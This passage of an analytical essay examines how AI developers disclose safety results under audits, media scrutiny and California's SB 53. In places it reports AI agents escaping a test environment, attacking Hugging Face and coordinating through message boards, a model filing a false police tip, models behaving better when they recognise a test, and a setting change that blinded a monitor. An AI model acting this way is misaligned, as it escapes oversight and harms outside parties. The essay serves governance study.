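Suppose a developer has two results to report. Its new model reliably refuses to help build a biological weapon, but in a trial, the software meant to detect misbehaviour by the company's own AI agents missed most of it. Under full disclosure, the developer would put both results in the system card. Under greenwash, it would describe the refusals at length and omit the monitoring trial, and under silence it would leave out both.

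Outsiders expect 70% of the developer's tests to go well, and the developer would lose 2(u − d) if exposed. If outsiders can only query the finished model, they prove concealment one time in ten, so the pressure, η, is 0.2. If they can also read internal records, they succeed half the time and η is 1. The table gives the value of each option on the same scale as before, where u = 1 and d = 0.

| Share of results the developer learns (θ) | Pressure (η) | Full disclosure | Greenwash | Silence | Choice |
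|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.64 | Greenwash |
| 80% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.64 | Full disclosure |
| 40% | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.17 | Greenwash |
| 40% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.15 | Silence |

Under weak scrutiny the developer greenwashes in both cases. Under strong scrutiny it admits the failure if outsiders think it has run most of the relevant tests. If they think it has run fewer than half, it stays silent, because a card without safety results then looks fairly innocent.

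### Two meanings of safetywashing

Critics of AI developers call misleading safety claims "safetywashing". Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, for people who portray themselves or their projects as more helpful to AI alignment than they are. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.) Scholl's example is a company that set out to train AI to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The definition covers selective reporting of test results, but also slogans that nobody can check.

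In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title term to mean presenting improvements in an AI's general capabilities as progress on safety. They measured the general ability of 26 chat models with tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked whether the models that scored well also ranked highly on benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of safety. General ability had a 78.7% correlation with scores on MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences. That is higher than the average correlation between two ordinary capability tests, which is 67.5%. A developer could therefore raise its MT-Bench score just by training a larger model and advertise the result as better alignment.

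Lyon and Maxwell's model doesn't cover the problem that study describes, though the AI models it tested are now old. A developer that safetywashes in this sense may have published every result it has. An audit for hidden failures would find nothing, because the error is in what readers think the test measures. A safety test that correlates with general capabilities isn't worthless, since a more capable model may well cause fewer accidents. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting each safety benchmark's correlation with general capabilities, so that readers can discount the scores.

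Two related terms cover different problems. *Safety Washing* uses its title phrase for evaluation methods that systematically overestimate how safe language models are, which can happen without any intent to mislead. "AI washing", the subject of *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026), usually means exaggerating a product's use of AI to look innovative.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

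Lyon and Maxwell assume that investors can check whatever a firm publishes and know exactly what it has left out. Neither assumption fits AI well. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings. A claim such as "the model refused 98% of dangerous requests" may be true, but readers can't learn much from it without seeing the requests.

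Documentation for freely downloadable models is often even vaguer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Almost every model had a card, and three quarters of the cards included safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often gave no test method or description of observed failures and relied on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", which no auditor could show to be false.

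Chae and colleagues also found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered governance and safety. Their measure counts keywords, so it could underrate a short but informative card. If users don't reward documentation, good developers have little reason to begin the unravelling that would expose the bad ones. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI firms can gain more from cues that make a product seem trustworthy than from disclosures that users can verify.

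Readers also don't know how many tests a developer ran. Suppose half of all models are safe and always pass a certain test, while an unsafe model passes 20% of the time by luck. If the developer ran the test once, a pass should raise a reader's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 83%. But if the developer ran the test five times and published its best result, an unsafe model would have a 67% chance of at least one pass, and the reader's confidence should rise to only 60%.

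This doubt hurts honest developers too. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits publicly to one experiment but can run more in private and publish only some of the outcomes. The audience doesn't know how many more the sender could run. If the audience is uncertain enough, and extra experiments would tempt the sender, the sender always does worse than if it could commit to publishing the first experiment alone. A developer could reduce the problem by registering its tests in advance, but only if outsiders could also rule out unregistered ones.

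### Bad news that helps attackers

A developer that publishes the prompts that defeated its safeguards gives attackers instructions, whereas a utility that publishes its emissions doesn't help anyone pollute. In the example, the heavily scrutinised developer that learns 80% of its results gets a payoff of 1 from full disclosure and 0.70 from greenwashing. If publishing the monitoring failure let attackers reduce the developer's payoff by more than 0.3, it would no longer want to disclose.

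Concern about attackers can justify withholding the details, but it rarely justifies withholding the result. The developer could say that its monitor missed most of the misbehaviour without explaining how the agents got past it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar division for models that companies use internally, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties. The paper acknowledges that even a summary carries reputational risk, because readers may dislike its contents.

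Secrecy may also protect less than it used to. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that as AI makes software flaws easier to find, attackers will discover them whether or not anyone discloses them. Still, as long as some secrecy is legitimate, readers can't tell whether a gap in a system card protects the public or the company. A developer with something to hide can therefore claim either that it didn't run the test or that publishing the result would endanger the public.

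### Failures that developers miss

In the model, a manager either knows a result for certain or knows nothing, but AI developers can also have results that are wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated evaluations found no severe misalignment in an experimental model that showed a strong tendency to join a simulated cyberattack. An AI model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in use, and the paper cites evidence that OpenAI's o3 mentioned the possibility of being tested in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in over 20% later.

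A developer that publishes a false pass in good faith hasn't greenwashed. But such errors make θ hard for outsiders to estimate, since a developer may run every test on its list and still understand its model poorly. Some developers might also prefer not to run the most awkward tests, for the same reasons as any firm facing an audit.

### Few developers

Estimates of r are unreliable because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Investors in a large industry can learn from hundreds of firms how often a type of project succeeds, but the public has few comparable AI developers to learn from, and each new model may behave differently from the last. People also disagree about r. A developer's enthusiasts may expect nearly every test to go well, while its critics expect most to go badly, so enthusiasts can read a system card as an admission of problems and critics can read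 the same card as a boast.

The small number of rivals could increase or reduce disclosure. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues suggest that developers may improve their practices to be seen as the best in their class. But customers with few alternatives may stay with a company after a scandal, which lowers P. Because each company watches the others closely, a frank report about a model's capabilities could also lead rivals to speed up their own work.

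### What access does to an audit

Most outside evaluators have tested AI models by sending prompts and reading the answers. This can show that a model behaves badly, but not whether the developer already knew. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. Evaluators could then compare a system card with test logs and incident reports, and interview the people who ran the tests. In the greenwashing model, such evidence raises α more than further prompting would, because it bears on what the developer knew.

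METR, an independent evaluation group, piloted this approach in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. For example, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitor ignored it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

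So embedded evaluators can raise θ as well as α, by telling a developer about failures it had missed. In the earlier table, a rise in α alone makes the developer that learns 40% of its results disclose nothing. If the evaluators also raise that share to 80%, and the public knows it, the developer discloses both results. This parallels Lyon and Maxwell's advice to combine activists' audits with environmental management systems.

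Access does not guarantee a thorough audit. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 after the company's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and in January 2026 they judged the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

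Developers can also decide whether to allow an audit, whereas Lyon and Maxwell's activist can audit a firm without its permission. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that companies may commission reviews when they expect good results. They add that voluntary reviews expose participating companies to legal and reputational risks that others avoid. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could likewise order the release of an AI evaluator's notes. A higher P then discourages the developer from accepting the audit.

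### Who can block publication

An auditor's discovery adds to the pressure on a developer only if it can reach the public. In the example, a developer that could block four out of five findings would bring η back down from 1 to 0.2 and greenwash again, even though the auditors knew far more than before.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe several possible terms:

| Terms | What the developer can keep from the public |
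|---|---|
| Exit clause | All the findings, though the purpose and dates of the review still come out |
| OpenAI's terms for the 2026 investigation | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the review's scope and terms |
| Terms proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | Security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |

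They recommend that developers have narrow redaction rights, and that the evaluator keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Without that statement, a developer could pass off an embarrassing omission as a security measure. Announcing only that a review took place could even reassure people who assume the developer passed.

Audit findings can improve a developer's conduct even if they stay private. METR identified a bug that had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. An auditor that only wants safer practice might therefore accept an exit clause in return for deeper access, but one that wants honest system cards would give up most of its leverage by doing so.

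Auditors also have to anticipate how developers will respond to what an audit can measure. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an auditor who adds random noise to published safety statistics to protect individuals' privacy. The developer decides which harms to reduce knowing where the audit is least precise, and the paper proves that this can create blind spots.

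### The media as a soft regulator

Journalists can put pressure on developers without any agreement about access. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, model populations of developers, who build either safe or unsafe products, and users, who decide whether to adopt them. Safe products cost more to build. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow one of two kinds of media. Good media investigate and are usually right, but users pay for them. Bad media are free and no more accurate than a coin toss. Over time, developers and users copy whichever strategies earn the most.

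In one of their settings, a developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product, safety costs it 0.1, and good media are right 90% of the time. Its average earnings then depend on what users do:

| What users do | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Follow good media | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Follow bad media | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Developers benefit from being safe only if enough users follow good media. But once nearly all products are safe, users stop paying for information they rarely need. With the other values in this setting, good media are worth their price of 0.05 only while more than about 12% of developers are unsafe. Below that level, users begin to adopt everything, unsafe developers return, and good media become valuable again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. Similarly, an activist who must find enough greenwash to justify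 the cost of its audits has less reason to audit once greenwash is rare.

Cooperation can also collapse. With the other costs held low, safe development broke down when good media cost more than about 0.35 or safety cost more than about 0.25. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also tried more than a million starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6% ended with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything. The media may therefore sustain good behaviour more easily than they can create it, although populations could escape this state in simulations where individuals sometimes switched strategy at random.

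Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add regulators and let commentators decide whether to investigate. A commentator earns a reputational benefit for a correct recommendation and suffers a loss for a wrong one. If every user follows the commentators, an investigation is worth its cost when that cost is less than

(chance of error without investigating) × (benefit of being right + loss from being wrong).

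If a lazy commentator is wrong half the time and the benefit and loss are each 1, an investigation is worthwhile at a cost of 0.5 but not at 5. When commentators investigate developers, the model can lead to safe AI that users trust even if regulators do nothing. When they investigate regulators instead, safe development still depends on effective regulation. If unsafe AI harms its users, the model also has a stable outcome in which nobody investigates, regulates, builds safely or adopts AI.

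Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the four roles. The models playing commentators chose to investigate when the reputational reward was high enough, as the theory predicts. The prompt gave each model the payoffs for every outcome, so the result shows how the models responded to stated incentives and is weak evidence about real journalists or companies.

Neither paper models selective disclosure. In both, developers choose only whether to be safe, and they lose customers when the media call their products unsafe, whether or not they concealed anything. The models therefore can't show whether investigative journalism leads developers to disclose more or less in their system cards. Lyon and Maxwell's model covers disclosure but holds performance fixed, so it can't show whether the threat of an audit would make developers safer.

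A model of AI developers would need to include both choices, along with the auditor's access and right to publish. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation that could examine part of this. In one proposed case, a developer would commit to a level of safety work, and a regulator would later check and penalise a broken promise. Another case would study a rule exposing developers' internal test results. The paper does not yet include an analysis of either.

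## AI developers' disclosure under outside scrutiny

Researchers began grading AI developers' disclosures in 2023, and watchdogs, evaluators and governments have since examined them more closely. This scrutiny may discipline developers, leading them to publish more of their failures, or deter them, leading them to publish or promise less. The record contains possible examples of both, along with many changes that scrutiny doesn't obviously explain.

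### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI companies on 100 indicators, each covering one kind of information, such as the energy used to train a model or the results of its risk evaluations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition and compares it with the first two.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
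|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six |

The rise in 2024 is decent evidence that outside scrutiny disciplines developers. The researchers asked companies for reports, and each company released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the increase. Some of this information was easy to disclose. For example, several companies clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data. But several also revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

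The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the test became more difficult. According to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers updated the indicators and made several of them stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. The group averages that Wan and colleagues report imply that these four averaged about 22 and the other nine about 49, so adding the four accounts for roughly half of the drop from 58.

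Scores also depend on the effort companies put into reporting, and those that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by five.

However, Meta and OpenAI did submit reports and still lost 29 and 14 points. Among the six companies in all three editions, they ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. AI21 Labs remained one of the top scorers, but it stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it had published the year before. The index shows these reductions in disclosure but doesn't link them to a penalty for having disclosed.

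The index isn't designed to detect greenwash. A company can earn the same point for publishing a terrible test result as for publishing a good one, and it can lose that point whether it hid a failure or never ran the test. The index therefore mildly penalises companies for staying silent, as the sceptical audience does in the unravelling argument.

That pressure seems too weak to start much unravelling. All five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, mainly sell to businesses, which may ask more of a supplier than the public does.

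### Promises that change without notice

The index scores what companies disclose at a single point in time. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, asks whether developers tell readers what they changed when they revise their safety frameworks. He traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and compared each revision with the developer's own account of it, such as a changelog or blog post.

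A commitment is any statement that the developer will follow a practice, however firm or weak its wording. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what happens as a result. He then asks whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

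If the account makes that clear, Zhu calls the change announced. If it mentions the commitment or its general class without saying what changed, he calls it partially announced. Otherwise the change is silent. The two versions of his "silent revision rate" are

- strict: (silent + partially announced) / all material changes;
- lenient: silent / all material changes.

Suppose a developer makes ten material changes. Its blog post clearly describes four, covers three with the remark that safeguards are now "less prescriptive", and omits the other three. The omission rate is 60% on the strict test, which counts the three vaguely described changes as omitted, and 30% on the lenient test, which does not.

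The actual results are similar. Eight of the revisions came with an account. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict test and 30% on the lenient one. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict test | Silent, lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
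| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to version 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Anthropic has published redlines, marked-up copies showing every edit, for five of its revisions. Zhu scores these as zero and leaves them out of the totals. But Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. It explained at length why it had loosened commitments that had applied regardless of what rivals did, but never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

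Zhu also finds that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, just under half of all material changes were unfavourable. Meta alone added 57 commitments in one revision.

On the strict test, developers were silent about 70% of unfavourable changes, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment and 62% of new commitments. If new commitments also count as good news, the gap between bad and good news shrinks from 18 percentage points to about 10. Still, in seven of the eight revisions, developers were silent about a larger share of unfavourable changes than of strengthened commitments.

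Google DeepMind's framework, for example, had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated research, such as by doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the revised text mentions only "historical rates".

This resembles greenwash, because the developer publicizes the improvements to its framework and leaves out the retreats. But the older text is usually still public, so anyone who compares the two versions can find what the announcement omitted. Zhu has published his collection of frameworks, which makes such checks easier. However, Anthropic withdrew three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers can't verify its published list of changes.

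The findings depend on many close judgements. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's Claude models assisted with the first pass and carried out the reliability checks. Two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but less on whether the developer had announced them. Their agreement scores on that question were 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

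Most of these disagreements concerned the line between announced and partially announced changes, which affects only the strict rate. On the same sample, that rate was 52% and 55% under the two models' classifications and 58% under Zhu's. When Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The general finding that developers leave many changes unexplained holds under these checks, but the exact figure of 64% is less certain.

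Zhu does not claim that developers conceal changes on purpose. Employees who write a changelog may describe the new policies they worked on and overlook what was removed. But he argues that oversight alone would not explain why unfavourable changes more often go unmentioned. Neither explanation involves fear of an audit, so the study is not evidence of deterrence.

### Watchdogs and late or missing documents

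Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a model card, a short document describing a model's tests and limits. It published one about three weeks later. Critics complained that the company had promised more at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking that promise, which the company denied.

Google had called the first release experimental and said the model card would come with general availability. The card appeared about two months before general availability, so the criticism may have shortened the delay. However, the critics had no evidence that Google was hiding a bad result.

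The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has made more specific accusations against OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" in cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's own account. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also act independently for long periods (Fortune, 2026). It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report.

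The second dispute concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with a new California law. In it, OpenAI says it will give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

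OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. The Midas Project replied that the older framework does not assess loss of control.

In the disclosure models' terms, OpenAI was silent about its loss-of-control tier. Outsiders could prove that the tier was missing because OpenAI had said in its framework that there would be one. They could not tell whether OpenAI had found a high risk and withheld it or had never assigned a tier. An auditor checking for greenwash would need to know which, but a regulator could enforce a law requiring companies to keep their promises without knowing.

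California sued OpenAI two months later, but the suit is not clearly a response to the Midas Project's complaint. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports that the case centres on an attack by OpenAI's agents and alleges breaches of consumer protection law and a public nuisance.

### A law that punishes broken promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report certain safety incidents, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Developers write the commitments in these frameworks themselves, as Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune.

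This gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer could promise to publish specific test results for every model. Customers' trust in that promise is worth $3 million to the developer, and keeping it costs $1 million. Even if the developer tries to keep the promise, it has a one in five chance of breaking it, and outsiders prove half of all breaches. A vague promise to "test responsibly" would be worth only $1.5 million and cost $0.2 million, but nobody could prove that the developer had broken it.

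If T is the total cost of being caught, in millions of dollars, the developer's options are worth

- make the specific promise and try to keep it: 2 − 0.1T;
- make the specific promise and ignore it: 3 − 0.5T;
- make the vague promise: 1.3.

| Total cost of being caught | The developer's best option |
|---|---|
| Below $2.5 million | Make the specific promise and ignore it |
| $2.5 million to $7 million | Make the specific promise and try to keep it |
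| Above $7 million | Make the vague promise |

In this example, a $1 million fine alone is too small to make the developer keep its promise. If a scandal would also cost it $10 million in business, the developer makes the vague promise instead. A stronger threat can therefore lead a developer to make a vague promise rather than one it would break, much as a stronger threat of audit can lead a company to disclose nothing rather than greenwash.

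A developer that rarely makes mistakes has less reason to be vague. If the chance of a mistake falls from 20% to 5%, the specific promise remains the best option as long as being caught would cost less than $28 million. Regulators could also rule out vague promises by specifying how detailed a framework must be.

There is little sign so far that the law has changed how developers write their frameworks. In Zhu's data, 78% of the changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before 2026 weakened, removed or moved them, compared with 72% in later revisions. The strict silent rate rose from 60% to 67%. Each comparison is based on a handful of revisions, and developers could have started preparing for the law before it took effect.

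OpenAI's risk tiers do not fit the prediction either. OpenAI promised to assess loss of control in its legally enforceable document, but its voluntary framework did not include that category. A developer trying to minimise its legal exposure would have included the category only in the voluntary framework.

The law also requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further and calls for a changelog. Zhu argues that a developer can satisfy either rule with a general explanation that leaves readers to find the individual changes themselves. He proposes that developers list every material change and its direction.

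The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. In the example above, outsiders would then prove far fewer than half of all breaches. If they proved one in ten, the developer would ignore the specific promise unless being caught cost it more than $12.5 million.

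In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, Ziosi (2026) defends the basic approach of SB 53. Developers know the most about their own systems, so the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to check their claims. Ziosi calls the law a first step and says California needs more capacity to evaluate AI systems and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Ziosi also wants the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

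The report identifies three early choices that will shape how the law works: which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials sort through incident reports. The second choice directly affects companies' incentive to be vague. The report has ties to the industry, as one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

### Evaluators who publish their criticism

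Anthropic published a report concluding that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR, the evaluation group that had tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, reviewed the report in October and tentatively agreed. It did so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

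In November, METR published a second assessment, based on internal data, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this conclusion on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

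The timing suggests that outside scrutiny disciplined Anthropic's disclosure, but the company may have decided before METR published. It also had to file accurate information with securities regulators, which was probably a stronger reason to be careful.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in the November assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore learned METR's conclusion but could not check much of the reasoning. For the October review, METR had also seen examples that were withheld from the public, and these led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

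The public evidence alone therefore gave too favourable an impression. But METR was free to warn readers of this, so withholding the examples did not fully protect Anthropic's reputation.

Evaluators can also report on practices across the industry. METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Such testimony lowers people's expectations of every developer, including any that monitors its models more thoroughly.

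### Failures that developers reported themselves

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the November lawsuit, OpenAI says it learned of the resulting attack only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it. Because Hugging Face already knew, OpenAI had little chance of keeping the episode quiet.

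OpenAI later revealed more. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI employees told a security conference in August that the models had worked together through message boards, and that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In Frenkel and colleagues' model, managers disclose more when outsiders tend to discover things the managers don't know, and OpenAI's behaviour after the attack fits that pattern.

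In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In July, one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

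After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, BP's rivals mostly added good news to their annual reports. Anthropic's report is one of the likelier examples of outside scrutiny prompting disclosure, since OpenAI's troubles had made people more suspicious of the whole industry. But Anthropic may also have expected the agencies to notice the activity themselves. The Philadelphia police still criticised the company for taking two months to detect and report the false tip.

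California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state also alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing selected incidents. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

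If the 19 published cases and the 80 losses of control were counts of the same thing, the public would have heard about fewer than a quarter of them. The counts may not be comparable, because one published case could cover several losses of control and some of the 80 may have been harmless. But a regulator with subpoena power can ask how many failures a developer knew about, and outsiders need that number to tell greenwashing from ignorance.

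The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents had escaped and misused other organisations' computers in the weeks before the attack, and the company "ignored or missed" the signs. Whether it ignored or missed them matters in the Lyon-Maxwell model. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it knew of a failure while reassuring the public. If it missed them, it had nothing to withhold, though its promise of constant oversight would still have been wrong.

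Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each customer who received a misleading assurance. The state also wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, which could cost the company more than the penalties.

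Other developers have a reason to disclose all their incidents if they think California sued because OpenAI withheld some, and a reason to say less if they think it sued because OpenAI's failures became widely known. This ambiguity doesn't arise in Lyon and Maxwell's model because the activist never punishes a firm that has disclosed everything, but a state that enforces consumer protection law cannot offer such immunity.

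Disclosing a bad result can also be good for business. A "Critical" cyber rating means that a model is dangerous, but customers and investors can also infer from it that the model is unusually capable. OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security. The disclosure may show candour, but it is weaker evidence of discipline than an admission that a safeguard failed, because OpenAI may have gained from making the disclosure.

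OpenAI's support for tougher regulation is similarly hard to interpret. It called for California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI may have become more worried about its own models and sincerely want a stronger law, or it may hope to prevent even stricter regulation, as firms do in Suijs and Wielhouwer's model.

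A third possible explanation is that tougher rules would hurt OpenAI's competitors more than OpenAI. The company said its new security measures had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research at great cost. Since it has already adopted them, it would gain if the law made smaller rivals do the same. Nothing OpenAI has published rules out any of these explanations, and more than one could be true.

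### Why the cause is hard to identify

Developers faced so many pressures in 2026 that it is hard to tell which one prompted a given disclosure. SB 53 took effect in January, the attack on Hugging Face came in July, the Midas Project made its accusation in mid-September, and California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. A developer that published an incident report in October could have been responding to any of these, or to private questions from customers and employees.

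There is also no good comparison group. OpenAI received a subpoena because its agents had attacked another company, so comparing it with a developer that received none would mix the effect of the investigation with the effect of the accident. Anthropic chose to give METR access. If it publishes more than its rivals, METR's reviews may have made it more open, or it may have invited them because it was already more open.

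The number of failures was also changing. As developers gave more capable agents more freedom, the agents had more opportunities to fail, and developers may have become better at noticing when they did. A rise in published incidents could therefore mean that more incidents happened, that developers knew about more of them, or that developers concealed a smaller share. A developer that published a quarter of its known failures every month would appear to become more open as the number of known failures grew.

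Deterrence is even harder to observe, because when a developer withholds a result for fear of a lawsuit, its published reports look the same as if it had never run the test. Zhu's method can detect the missing result only if the developer had promised to publish it.

SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers, so a researcher could compare companies just above and just below the size threshold before and after January 2026. But few companies are near the threshold, and the smaller ones may copy the larger ones' documents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, but a comparison between states would add little because a developer usually publishes the same system card everywhere.

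Regulators would learn more from developers' private records. They could ask each developer how many safety tests it had completed and how many had gone badly, then compare those numbers with its system cards from before and after an investigation began. The European Union's AI Office already receives framework updates from the companies that have signed its code, so it could calculate Zhu's silent revision rate for each company. To measure greenwash, it would also need the test results the companies left out.
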